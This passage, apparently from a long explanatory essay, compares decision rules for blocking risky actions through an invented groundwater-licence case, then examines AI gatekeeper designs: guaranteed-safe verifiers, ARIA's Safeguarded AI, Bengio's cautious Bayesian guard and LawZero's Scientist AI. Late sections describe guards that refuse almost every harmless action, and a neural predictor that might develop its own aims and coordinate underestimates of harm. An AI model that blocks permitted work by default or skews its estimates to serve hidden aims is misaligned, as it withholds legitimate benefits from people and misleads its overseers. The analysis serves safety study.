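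Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem requires strong assumptions. He points out that the utility function Weitzman used would have society pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of it hitting Earth. People do not behave this way, and it is hard to see why they should. A fat tail is also not enough to make the sum infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, people's aversion to risk must exceed the tail's exponent, which is lower for fatter tails, by at least 1.

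To estimate the exponent, he examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. Taking an exponent of 3, he calculated that the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", though he accepted that extreme events sometimes matter a great deal.

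Nordhaus's margin is smaller than it sounds. Pindyck gives the range of risk aversion in economic research as about 1.5 to at least 4, and some of Nordhaus's own estimates of the exponent were as low as 2.3. Sixty years of national disasters also cannot show how bad an unprecedented global one might be, which was Weitzman's original point. But Nordhaus's asteroid example is a good objection to any rule that would let an arbitrarily small chance of catastrophe justify an arbitrarily large cost.

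The dispute matters less for most permits, because Weitzman himself exempts cases where the total damage has a known limit. One aquifer is only a small part of a country's wealth, so an authority that cited the dismal theorem against the factory would be misusing it.

Extreme but finite losses can still change the decision. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a failure of the aquifer would cost £20 billion instead of £500 million, because a city would lose its water supply. The average cost of a failure rises to £695 million and the threshold falls to 5.8 per cent. The weighted estimate of 6.3 per cent is above that, so the authority should refuse the licence. Nordhaus illustrates a useful check with the example of deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings. Planners start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then add rarer ones and see whether the safe distance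 stops changing. The authority could likewise add rarer and costlier failures until the threshold stops changing. If it never does, the authority needs a rule other than expected value.

### Numbers that look more exact than they are

Pindyck criticises integrated assessment models, which combine a climate model with an economic one to estimate the harm from emissions in money. He calls them "close to useless" for judging policy, mainly because modellers can choose almost any discount rate and almost any damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. He thinks neither theory nor adequate data supports any particular damage function at high temperatures. Nordhaus supported his damage function by citing an IPCC estimate that 4°C of warming would reduce output by 1 to 5 per cent, but the IPCC had taken that estimate from a survey of similar models.

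Weitzman shows that the choice of damage function can make extreme warming look minor. The damage function in Nordhaus's model, extended to 10°C of warming, implies a loss of 19 per cent of world output. If that happened in 200 years and the economy grew by 2 per cent a year until then, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. A gatekeeper using this function would hardly ever block an action because of extreme warming, however high its projected probability. Nordhaus never meant the function to be used for such high temperatures, though.

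The climate half of these models is also weak because its results are so sensitive to feedbacks. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. With feedbacks such as extra water vapour, the warming is this figure divided by 1 − *f*, where *f* is their combined strength. The warming is 3°C if *f* is 0.6, 6°C if it is 0.8, and 12°C if it is 0.9, so when *f* is high, a modest error in it causes a large error in the warming.

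Some modellers answered that they could assign probabilities to the uncertain settings and run the models many times. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, does not accept this remedy. The probabilities would also be guesses, and thousands of runs could make them look like measurements.

Pindyck compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, and does not conclude that governments should do nothing. He suggests that experts should agree on a plausible range of catastrophes and rough probabilities for them, as analysts did for nuclear war. This is still an expected-value calculation, but it has few enough inputs that people can argue about each one. The water authority could give the factory one page listing the benefit, the loss, the projected year of failure, the discount rate and the range of probabilities. The factory could then check whether a reasonable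 change to any one of them would reverse the refusal.

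## When does precaution justify a block?

The expected-value rule needs a probability, and the factory, its neighbours and the water authority may never agree on one. A precautionary rule lets the authority refuse the licence without that agreement if there is a plausible threat of serious harm. Published versions of the precautionary principle differ so much that the factory would get its licence under some of them and not under others.

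### An excuse, a duty and a burden of proof

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle does not require a ban. The water authority could not grant the licence merely on the grounds that its models disagree, but it could grant the licence on condition that the factory meters its wells.

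A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners agreed on SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* in 1998. It creates a duty to take precautions against threats of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

That burden could settle the licence case before anyone argues about weights. With estimates from 2 to 40 per cent, the authority cannot prove that the pumping is dangerous, nor can the factory prove that it is safe, so whichever bears the burden loses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that proponents have to show safety only up to some standard, not with absolute certainty, as is commonly misunderstood. An authority that reverses the burden should therefore publish the standard, so that the factory knows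 what evidence would be enough.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects what people find out. A factory has a reason to pay for drilling if it must show that its pumping is safe, but a reason to avoid drilling if it may pump until somebody proves harm. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has suggested sharing the burden, so that opponents must offer some evidence of serious harm and the proponent must supply information about the project.

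A precaution need not be a refusal. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) describes law professor Richard Stewart's classification of the principle, in which some versions require a margin of safety, others the best available technology, and others a prohibition. For the factory, these might mean pumping well below the rate at which the models project trouble, installing equipment to recycle water, or getting no licence. A gatekeeper that can only accept or refuse has to apply every version as a prohibition.

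### Precaution in beliefs, procedures and decisions

Some philosophers treat the precautionary principle as a rule about what to believe, or at least what to assume. On this view, a regulator should accept that something is harmful on weaker evidence than a scientist would normally want. Toxicologists do something similar when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. Until there is better evidence, they assume for safety that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals, even though they don't believe it.

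This is harmless when everyone can see the safety factor, but risky when the caution is hidden in an estimate. If the authority's modellers doubled Model E's weight to be on the safe side, the factory would lose its licence because of that change alone, and the board would think the new estimate was what the modellers actually believed. If the board had already lowered its threshold out of caution, it would be counting the same worry twice. It is better to put the caution in the threshold, where the board has to answer for it.

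Others read the principle as governing procedure, meaning the arguments an authority may use, the people it must hear and the alternatives it must examine. The Wingspread Statement requires an open process that includes people who may be affected and considers every alternative, including no action. An AI that blocks actions could violate these requirements even if all its blocks were correct.

As a decision rule, the precautionary principle has to determine which action to take. Carter and Peterson note that there is no standard decision-rule version of the principle, so economists and philosophers have mostly borrowed existing rules.

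### Rules that need no agreed weights

Under each groundwater model, the expected net value of the licence is £40 million minus £500 million times the model's predicted chance of failure. Refusal is worth zero under every model. An option's "regret" under a model is how much less it would yield than the best option if that model were right.

| Model | Net value of granting (£ million) | Regret if the authority grants | Regret if it refuses |
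|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| D | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| E | −160 | 160 | 0 |

The simplest worst-case rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It ignores probabilities, so it would rule out any licence under which the aquifer could conceivably fail. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder rule for people who have a set of probabilities instead of one. It calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected value of granting the licence is −£160 million and refusing it is worth zero, so the rule supports a block.

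In the licence case, this means comparing the highest estimate with the break-even threshold of 8 per cent. Model D's estimate alone would be enough for a refusal. But the rule does not always lead to a block. If the parties agree that Model E deserves a weight between 2 and 8 per cent, the highest defensible chance of failure is 7.4 per cent, the licence is worth at least £3 million, and it is granted. If they allow weights of up to 20 per cent, the lowest value is −£18 million and the licence is refused. Deciding which probabilities belong in the set therefore has more influence on the outcome than choosing the rule.

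Critics also object that worst-case rules give up large gains for slightly more safety. Under maximin, an option worth either 7 or 6 ranks above one worth either 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely.

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret is 160 for granting the licence and 30 for refusing it, so this rule also leads to a block. Unlike the worst-case rule, it counts the benefits lost by refusing. If Model E's estimate were 13 per cent instead of 40, the maximum regret for granting would be only 25 and the factory would get its licence, although it would still be refused under the worst-case rule.

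Supporters of the two rules disagree about which is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save, but only by harming the animals that drink from it. He scored the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. If the treatment fails, the total is −17, whereas leaving the lake alone can do no worse than −12, so the worst-case rule favors leaving it alone. Minimax regret favors treatment, because the most anyone could regret after treating the lake is the harm to the animals (5), while the most they could regret after leaving it alone is the loss of a lake they could have saved, minus that harm (12 − 5 = 7). Hansson thought that leaving the lake alone was the precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

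The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives one weight to an option's worst result and the rest to its best. If the weight on the worst is *w*, the licence scores 30(1 − *w*) − 160*w*, or 30 − 190*w*, and the authority grants it only if *w* is below about 0.16. The three middle models don't affect the score, so it would not improve even if all three gave an estimate of 2 per cent. The weight also works much like a probability, although the rule was meant to avoid the need for one. Setting it at 0.16 has the same effect as assuming that either Model A or Model E is right and that E has a 16 per cent chance of being right.

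### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule that keeps probabilities but gives bad outcomes more weight. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds a fraction of the improvement that a better one would bring. In the licence case, the worst outcome is a net loss of £460 million, and the result is £500 million better if the aquifer survives. With a 6.3 per cent chance of failure, the expected-value rule multiplies that £500 million by 0.937. A cautious person might multiply it by 0.937 squared, or 0.878, which gives £439 million. The licence is then worth −£21 million, so the authority refuses it.

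With this degree of caution, the threshold falls from 8 to about 4 per cent, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh the risk. At the same 6.3 per cent, a licence worth more than about £61 million would pass, but it would fail under a rule based only on the worst outcome, whatever its value.

Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are with their own lives. When someone chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, she argues, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The farms and towns around the aquifer did not choose the risk, so by her argument the authority would have reason to be cautious on their behalf. She also notes that attitudes to risk matter much less when people face the same gamble many times, because the results average out. An authority with hundreds of licences might therefore decide mostly by expected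 value, unless it used the same five models for all of them, in which case the errors might not average out.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) gives two reasons for paying special attention to bad cases. One is that nobody can put a precise probability on them, and the other is that they deserve extra weight even when somebody can. Buchak prefers the second. The authority should know which reason it is relying on, because drilling for the clay layer that only Model E includes might remove the first but would not affect the second.

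### Plans that work under every model

The rules so far are for choosing among options that somebody has already listed. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, is a way to find better options. Analysts test a plan in many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in the most likely one. The Bureau of Reclamation used this approach when it tested Colorado River policies in 1,200 futures.

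The factory's full licence fails if Model E is right, so the authority might add a stop line, a water level at which pumping must end. Suppose the stop line reduces the licence's value to £25 million but prevents nine out of ten failures.

| Option (net value in £ million) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 30 | 20 | 15 | −10 | −160 |
| Licence with a stop line | 24 | 23 | 22.5 | 20 | 5 |
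| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stop line costs £6 million if Model A is right and beats both alternatives under every other model. Refusal was better than the full licence under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret, but the stop line is now the best option under both. A gatekeeper following either rule would license the factory if it could attach a condition, but would refuse if it could only say yes or no.

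The result depends on whether the stop line works. To break even under Model E, the stop line has to prevent at least seven in eight failures, which it cannot do if the clay starts to compact before the wells show any change. The factory and its neighbours can investigate whether that would happen, but they could argue indefinitely about how much weight to give Model E.

Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, argues that precaution should mean robustness. He describes an effort to save the Sumatran rhino, in which an expected-value analysis favoured breeding the animals in captivity. Policymakers followed it, with disastrous results. A later team asked how wrong the original estimates could be before each option stopped being acceptable, and found that captive breeding was best only if the estimates were nearly right. With larger errors, a new reserve was the better choice. Sprenger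 acknowledges that this method explores errors around a first guess and does not help much if that guess is wildly wrong.

Sprenger would consider a risky action cautious enough if structurally different models all indicate that the danger may be negligible. The full licence fails that test because of Models D and E. But even a plan that works under all five models may fail in the real valley if the models share an error.

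### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's main objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it gives no guidance. If it prohibits any action with a possible risk to health or the environment, it also prohibits most refusals to act, because those carry risks too. Slow approval of new medicines protects people from bad drugs and deprives them of good ones. Countries that ban nuclear power may burn more coal. Restrictions on genetically modified crops might delay "golden rice", which could improve health in poor countries.

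Sunstein's most detailed case is arsenic in American drinking water. Tightening the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than 100. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared the cost would force some local water systems to close, leaving their customers to dig private wells with even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the strong principle appeals to people because they look at one risk at a time.

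He accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, which he calls a truism, though a useful one. In a survey he cites, almost a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure there was a problem.

The economist Alan Randall replied that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Some evidence supports him. The OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach* cites a study of 88 alleged cases of excessive precaution, only four of which were found to have led to unnecessary measures. But false blocks are hard to detect, so the study is better evidence that critics exaggerate than that such blocks are rare.

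Another reply is to limit when the principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use the worst-case rule only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the options the rule rejects could have unacceptable results, and the threats are realistic.

The licence only partly meets these conditions. The weights are certainly insecure. Model E's threat is realistic if there is a geological reason to expect clay. European courts similarly do not accept a purely hypothetical risk as grounds for a restriction. Whether failure would be unacceptable depends on whether the towns could get water elsewhere. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because a region that needs jobs may care a great deal about £40 million. The authority would find it easier to justify applying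 the worst-case rule to a bottling plant that added little to the local economy and threatened a city's only source of drinking water. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, objects that ordinary precautions in navigation match people's intuitions better than his rule does.

The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction, but he also requires precautions to be proportionate, which means they must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the cheapest of the consistent precautions.

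Suppose a rule requires the authority to prevent anything that might, on some credible model, destroy an aquifer. If the factory would respond to a refusal by moving to the next valley and pumping a similar aquifer there, the rule also forbids the refusal. Steel's remedy is to keep the safety target but require stronger evidence, raising the standard only until the rule no longer forbids its own precaution. If a survey had found signs of clay in the first valley and there was no such evidence for the second, a rule that required physical evidence could consistently block the first project. Efficiency would then favour the stop line over a refusal, provided that it protected the aquifer well enough. The factory could therefore accept the threat and still object that a cheaper precaution would have dealt with it.

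### Is the principle incoherent?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that precaution conflicts with other reasonable principles of choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument and disputes it.

| Result (in points) | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 (catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the first action | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
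| Chance under the second action | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both actions are worth zero on average, so someone who trades probabilities against values will find them equally good. But the first is much more likely to cause a catastrophe, so someone following a precautionary rule must prefer the second. The two approaches therefore contradict each other here.

Peterson's proof works without exact probabilities. He assumes that people can rank all their options consistently, that they never prefer an option that does worse whatever happens, and that a lower chance of catastrophe can exactly offset a worse mix of ordinary results. He then adds a version of precaution that he thought no supporter could reject: if one of two actions is sufficiently more likely to cause an equally bad catastrophe, people should choose the other, unless the risks are negligible. These four conditions cannot all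 hold, so he rejected precaution, at least as a decision rule.

Boyer-Kassem makes three objections. First, Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but precaution may matter most when they cannot, as when manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons without suspecting that these would damage the ozone layer. Second, supporters of precaution reject Peterson's assumption about offsetting, because they hold that no ordinary gain makes up for a catastrophe. Third, Peterson's version takes account of only the most likely route to catastrophe. Suppose there are two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant, one that could kill the repair team in a single fairly likely situation and another that could kill them in many less likely ones. The second may be more dangerous overall, yet anyone following Peterson's version would choose it.

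The philosopher Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, repaired much of the proof. His theorems do not require people to compare every pair of outcomes in likelihood or value. The main theorem needs only one pair of options where the option with the substantially higher risk of catastrophe is still acceptable. This directly contradicts the precautionary rule, under which such an option is never acceptable. His version also adds up all the situations that lead to the catastrophe, which avoids the problem with the nuclear plant. He does not try to cover cases where nobody can list any outcomes, because he doubts that the principle has interesting implications for them.

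Another of his theorems concerns a stricter rule, which treats two actions alike if they are equally likely to end in some catastrophe. Suppose two projects each have a 10 per cent chance of disaster. In the first, the disaster would probably be the loss of a town's water supply, and in the second, a city's. Under the rule, both are acceptable, although the first is plainly better.

Supporters of precaution can avoid Stewart's main theorem by refusing all trade-offs between safety and benefits, but few public bodies could do so honestly. If the water authority has ever licensed a clearly riskier project because it was worth more, it cannot tell the factory that it never trades safety for benefits, and has to explain why it accepted that trade-off before but refuses it now.

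Stewart suggests a way to keep both kinds of reasoning. The authority first keeps only the options that are best under at least one acceptable set of probabilities, then applies the worst-case rule to them. In the licence case, refusal is never the best of the three options, so the authority discards it and then chooses the stop line over the full licence. Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the steps, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. Their order suits people who think that a large gain never justifies even a small rise in the risk of catastrophe.

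### Refusal is not always safe

All these calculations set the value of refusal at zero. That assumption is convenient for a new factory, but it would be badly wrong for many actions a gatekeeper might block.

In an invented example, a vaccine trial enrols 10,000 volunteers during an epidemic, and the most pessimistic safety model projects 20 deaths among them. If the gatekeeper counts no harm from refusing, the worst-case rule blocks the trial. But refusing would delay the vaccine by three months, in which time a working vaccine would save 6,000 lives, and estimates of its chance of working range from 20 to 60 per cent. Refusal would therefore lead to between 1,200 and 3,600 deaths on average, and a gatekeeper who counted those deaths would allow the trial under the same rule.

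A gatekeeper might refuse a power line because an ecological model projects damage to a wetland, even though the line would connect wind farms that replace coal. The OECD argues that regulators should compare the risks of low-carbon energy with the harm from climate change, not with a world without risk, and that the cautious decision is often to use the technology with safeguards. This argument is persuasive for a country's energy policy, but any developer could use it to defend any project. For a single line, the authority needs to know how much longer coal plants would run without it and whether another route would spare the wetland.

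Defenders of precaution can reply that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to benefit them, so the benefits lost by refusing should count for less. This is plausible when refusing to act means leaving people alone, but less so for a gatekeeper, which stops other people from acting. An authority that blocks a vaccine trial prevents researchers from helping patients, which is worse than failing to help.

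The water authority can check how much the zero matters without a precise estimate. Suppose a refusal would cost the region the same amount whichever model is right, perhaps because an existing plant would close. The authority would then grant the full licence under minimax regret if that cost exceeded £65 million, and under the worst-case rule if it exceeded £160 million. If no credible estimate comes near these figures, the refusal stands. The authority should also count losses outside its own area, such as damage to the next valley's aquifer if the factory moves there. Its software will probably omit these losses unless the authority makes someone responsible for estimating them.

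## How do AI gatekeepers decide, and how well do they work?

Most designs for AI gatekeepers treat doing nothing as the safe option, the same assumption that gave refusing the factory's licence a value of zero. They differ in how they estimate harm. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that an action is safe enough, while others would accept a cautious estimate drawn from many theories of how the world works. For AI agents that carry out tasks with software, researchers have also tested guards in which a second AI model predicts what an action will do.

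### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks an action against both and produces evidence that the action meets the specification, ideally a proof that a simple program can confirm.

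In the licence case, the world model would be the five groundwater models and their weights. The specification might require the aquifer's chance of failing within 30 years to be below 8 per cent, and the verifier would calculate whether the factory's pumping meets that limit. This division would help a refused party, who could challenge each part on different grounds. The factory's hydrologist could dispute the world model without examining the software, and the neighbouring towns could argue about the 8 per cent limit even if they knew no hydrology.

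The definition of a "guaranteed safe" system includes two demanding conditions. The specification should express society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and err on the side of caution where it cannot be exact. For a 30-year licence, the model would have to account for new towns, changes in farming and undiscovered layers of clay.

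Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, partly because conditions change over long periods. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the figure fell below 0.4 per cent once engineers had a better theory. The comparison is less encouraging for long-range projections, because engineers could check their theory against many bridges, including ones that had collapsed. Hydrologists have no similar record of how aquifers respond to 30 years of pumping by a new factory.

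### Britain's gatekeeper programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, started a programme in 2024 to build a gatekeeper of this kind. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first director, David Dalrymple (2024), planned to use advanced AI for most of the work. AI systems would help experts write a world model and a specification, which people would audit. Other AI systems would search for proofs, and a third group would learn to control something useful, such as a power grid, in a way that the verifier could check. If nobody could give a probability for an unknown, the verifier could assume the worst case.

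The example specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This is a sensible limit on an AI that acts, but it does not protect against one that refuses. If a gatekeeper blocks a vaccine trial, the patients who die for lack of the vaccine would also have died if the AI had done nothing, so their deaths do not count toward the limit. A gatekeeper that refused every request would satisfy the specification. Dalrymple also pointed to research on a form of minimax regret, which would include losses from inaction, and wanted a backup controller to take over when the verifier could not approve the main one. A backup controller suits a power grid, which must keep running, better than it suits a new factory.

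The programme's list of possible uses included infectious disease epidemiology and climate prediction, especially under different interventions. But its early demonstrations were meant to be in fields that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". These were fields where the main difficulty was not a lack of scientific consensus or detailed measurements, and where small differences in starting conditions would not swamp the result. Global temperature meets these criteria fairly well, but they rule out rainfall in one valley, the date of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation and the size of an epidemic three months ahead.

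In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its machine-learning strand shortly before choosing whom to fund, and moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the abilities the programme had meant to develop.

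His successor, Nora Ammann, added a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the plan dated May 2026. The original programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on that had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its specifications can still compare harm with what would happen if the AI did nothing.

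Ammann writes that the tools should make models of climate, epidemics and the economy easier to audit and more useful to decision-makers, and that the goal "is not certified autonomy". She expects that this may mean checking the models for consistency rather than correctness. A consistency check could catch a groundwater model that assumes one rainfall figure in its first half and a different one in its second, but not one that leaves out clay that is present in the ground.

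### What a proof can cover

Critics of guaranteed safety object that a proof applies only to a model, and that nobody can prove the model matches the world. Engineers used formal checks on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but those checks covered program errors, not the landing as a whole. Even a perfect model needs accurate starting measurements. Hydrologists, for example, have to infer the structure of many square kilometres of rock from a few boreholes.

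Supporters reply that a model can be true without being exact. If a model gives only an upper limit on a temperature, and the limit is right, any proof that relies on the limit is sound whatever the exact temperature is. The groundwater modellers could allow for every thickness of clay that the local geology permits. Their proof would be more trustworthy, but it would probably support a licence for only a small amount of pumping. A gatekeeper will refuse more harmless projects when its model has to cover a wider range of possibilities.

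Supporters also say that critics have misunderstood what they want to prove. For machines that make DNA, they proposed to prove that a machine could make only sequences on a list approved by biologists, not to predict what each sequence would do to a human body. The water authority could likewise require proof that the factory's pump software will switch the pumps off when the measured water level reaches the stop line. This claim concerns a program and a sensor reading, which engineers can check, and people would still decide where to set the line.

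Critics also complain that supporters cite simple, well-understood systems when arguing that proofs are feasible, but powerful AI in the open world when arguing that they are necessary. One critic asked why a system with a guarantee would still need monitoring. The guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, so someone has to watch for when it doesn't. ARIA has moved close to the critics' position by starting with software and not seeking certified autonomy for scientific models, though it gave other reasons for the change.

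### A cautious estimate from many theories

A gatekeeper can do without a proof if it has several theories and some evidence about which is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how to put an upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. Following the majority of theories is dangerous if the true one is in the minority. Following whichever theory predicts the highest probability of harm is safe as long as one of the theories is true, but it gives implausible theories too much influence.

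One compromise is to apply the worst-case rule only to theories that are plausible enough. The gatekeeper ranks the theories by their current weight, from most to least likely. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction, alpha, of the combined weight of that theory and all the likelier ones. If the probability of harm under any of the kept theories is above the blocking threshold, the gatekeeper refuses the action.

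| Model | Weight | Combined weight so far | Weight as a fraction of the combined weight | Chance that the aquifer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 5% |
| D | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 10% |
| E | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 40% |

With a blocking threshold of 8 per cent, the choice of alpha decides the factory's case.

| Alpha | Models kept | Highest estimate | Decision | Guarantee if the models started with equal weights |
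|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B, C | 5% | Allow | None |
| 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 10% | Refuse | Just under 50% |
| 0.05 | All five | 40% | Refuse | Just under 75% |
| Just under 0.01 | All five | 40% | Refuse | 95% |

The guarantee is the probability that the gatekeeper never drops the true theory, however much data arrives. As long as the true theory is kept, the true chance of harm cannot exceed the highest estimate among the kept theories. Unlucky data could lower the true theory's weight, but the probability that it ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in 20. Each groundwater model started at 0.20, and a twentieth of that is 0.01, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an alpha below 0.01.

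Model E's weight has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, a quarter of its starting value. If the modellers calculated the weights by Bayes' rule, a fall this large could happen up to one time in four even if Model E were right. An authority that dismissed Model E as "ruled out" by the data would be overstating the evidence.

But the guarantee is of little use to the factory. The authority learns only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of failure is at most 40 per cent. To get the licence under that guarantee, the factory would need new data about 19 times as probable under Models A, B and C as under Model D, and about six times as probable as under Model E. Drilling to check for clay might rule out Model E, but Model D would still block the licence.

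Consulting more models makes the rule stricter. If the authority started with 50 equally weighted models, alpha would have to be below 0.001 for the same guarantee, and a very unlikely model could block the licence. But using fewer models makes it more likely that the true one is missing. If all five omit the same crack in the rock, the guarantee does not apply, whatever the value of alpha.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for cases where each observation is independent of the others. It multiplies each theory's weight by its estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. In the licence case, Model E's product is 2 per cent (0.05 × 40 per cent) and Model D's is 1.5 per cent, so the rule uses Model E's estimate of 40 per cent. The rule becomes safe only after enough data, and the proof does not show how much is enough. It also assumes independent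 observations, which a well's monthly water levels are not.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An AI agent gets up to 25 pulls, and the reward varies from pull to pull. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, as a company's most profitable options may be when profit conflicts with safety. The agent must work out which of 1,024 equally likely patterns determines the rewards, and every pull gives it more evidence.

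The team ran 10,000 episodes with each type of guard. When alpha was close to 0, the guard refused almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When alpha was close to 1, the guard rarely refused anything and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guard did about as well as one that averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

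In this experiment, a 95 per cent guarantee would require an alpha below about 0.00005, because the true pattern starts with a weight of only 1 in 1,024. The guard blocks nearly everything when alpha is that low. At high values of alpha, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

The experiment also included a "cheating" guard, which knew the true probability of an explosion for every action. Even this guard allowed frequent explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10 per cent, because taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. A water authority would have the same problem if it granted 25 separate licences that each carried a true risk of 8 per cent, because the chance of at least one aquifer failing would be 88 per cent. A gatekeeper that decides thousands of licences may therefore take on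 too much total risk with a threshold that looks cautious for a single licence.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The researchers suggest that the AI could learn from a human mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. For long-range projections, refusal also limits what anyone can learn. In the experiment, an episode ended if the guard rejected every arm, so the agent gathered no more evidence. An authority that refuses every factory will likewise have little new evidence about how its aquifers respond to pumping, so the alarming models will keep their weight.

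### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The five groundwater models are simple enough that people can calculate their weights. A general-purpose gatekeeper would have to use a neural network to estimate the weights of a vast number of theories, and the network might develop aims of its own during training. Its estimates of harm might then serve those aims. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, wants to prevent this with a design it calls Scientist AI.

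*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety case. Before training, a program labels most written sources as claims that somebody made. "A consultant wrote that the aquifer is safe" is then a fact to explain, while "the aquifer is safe" is a separate hypothesis that needs a probability. Developers train the network to match the probabilities that the data support, and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. Separate code, which people can audit, takes any actions and decides whether to release an answer.

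This code uses the network to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when the difference exceeds a set limit. The designers measure the difference in log-odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. On this scale, raising a risk from 20 to 50 per cent counts the same as raising it from one in a million to four in a million, because both multiply the odds by four. The design sets a floor on probabilities to avoid infinite values, but whoever installs the gatekeeper would have to choose it carefully, because too low a floor would make the system block answers over trivial risks.

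The argument for safety is that a network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, over many questions, to cause a disaster on purpose. Such networks should be extremely rare among equally accurate networks, and training does not reward becoming one. The chance of ending up with a dangerous network is therefore at most the initial share of dangerous networks multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. The authors have not measured either number. They give reasons to expect both to be small, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, says they have proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

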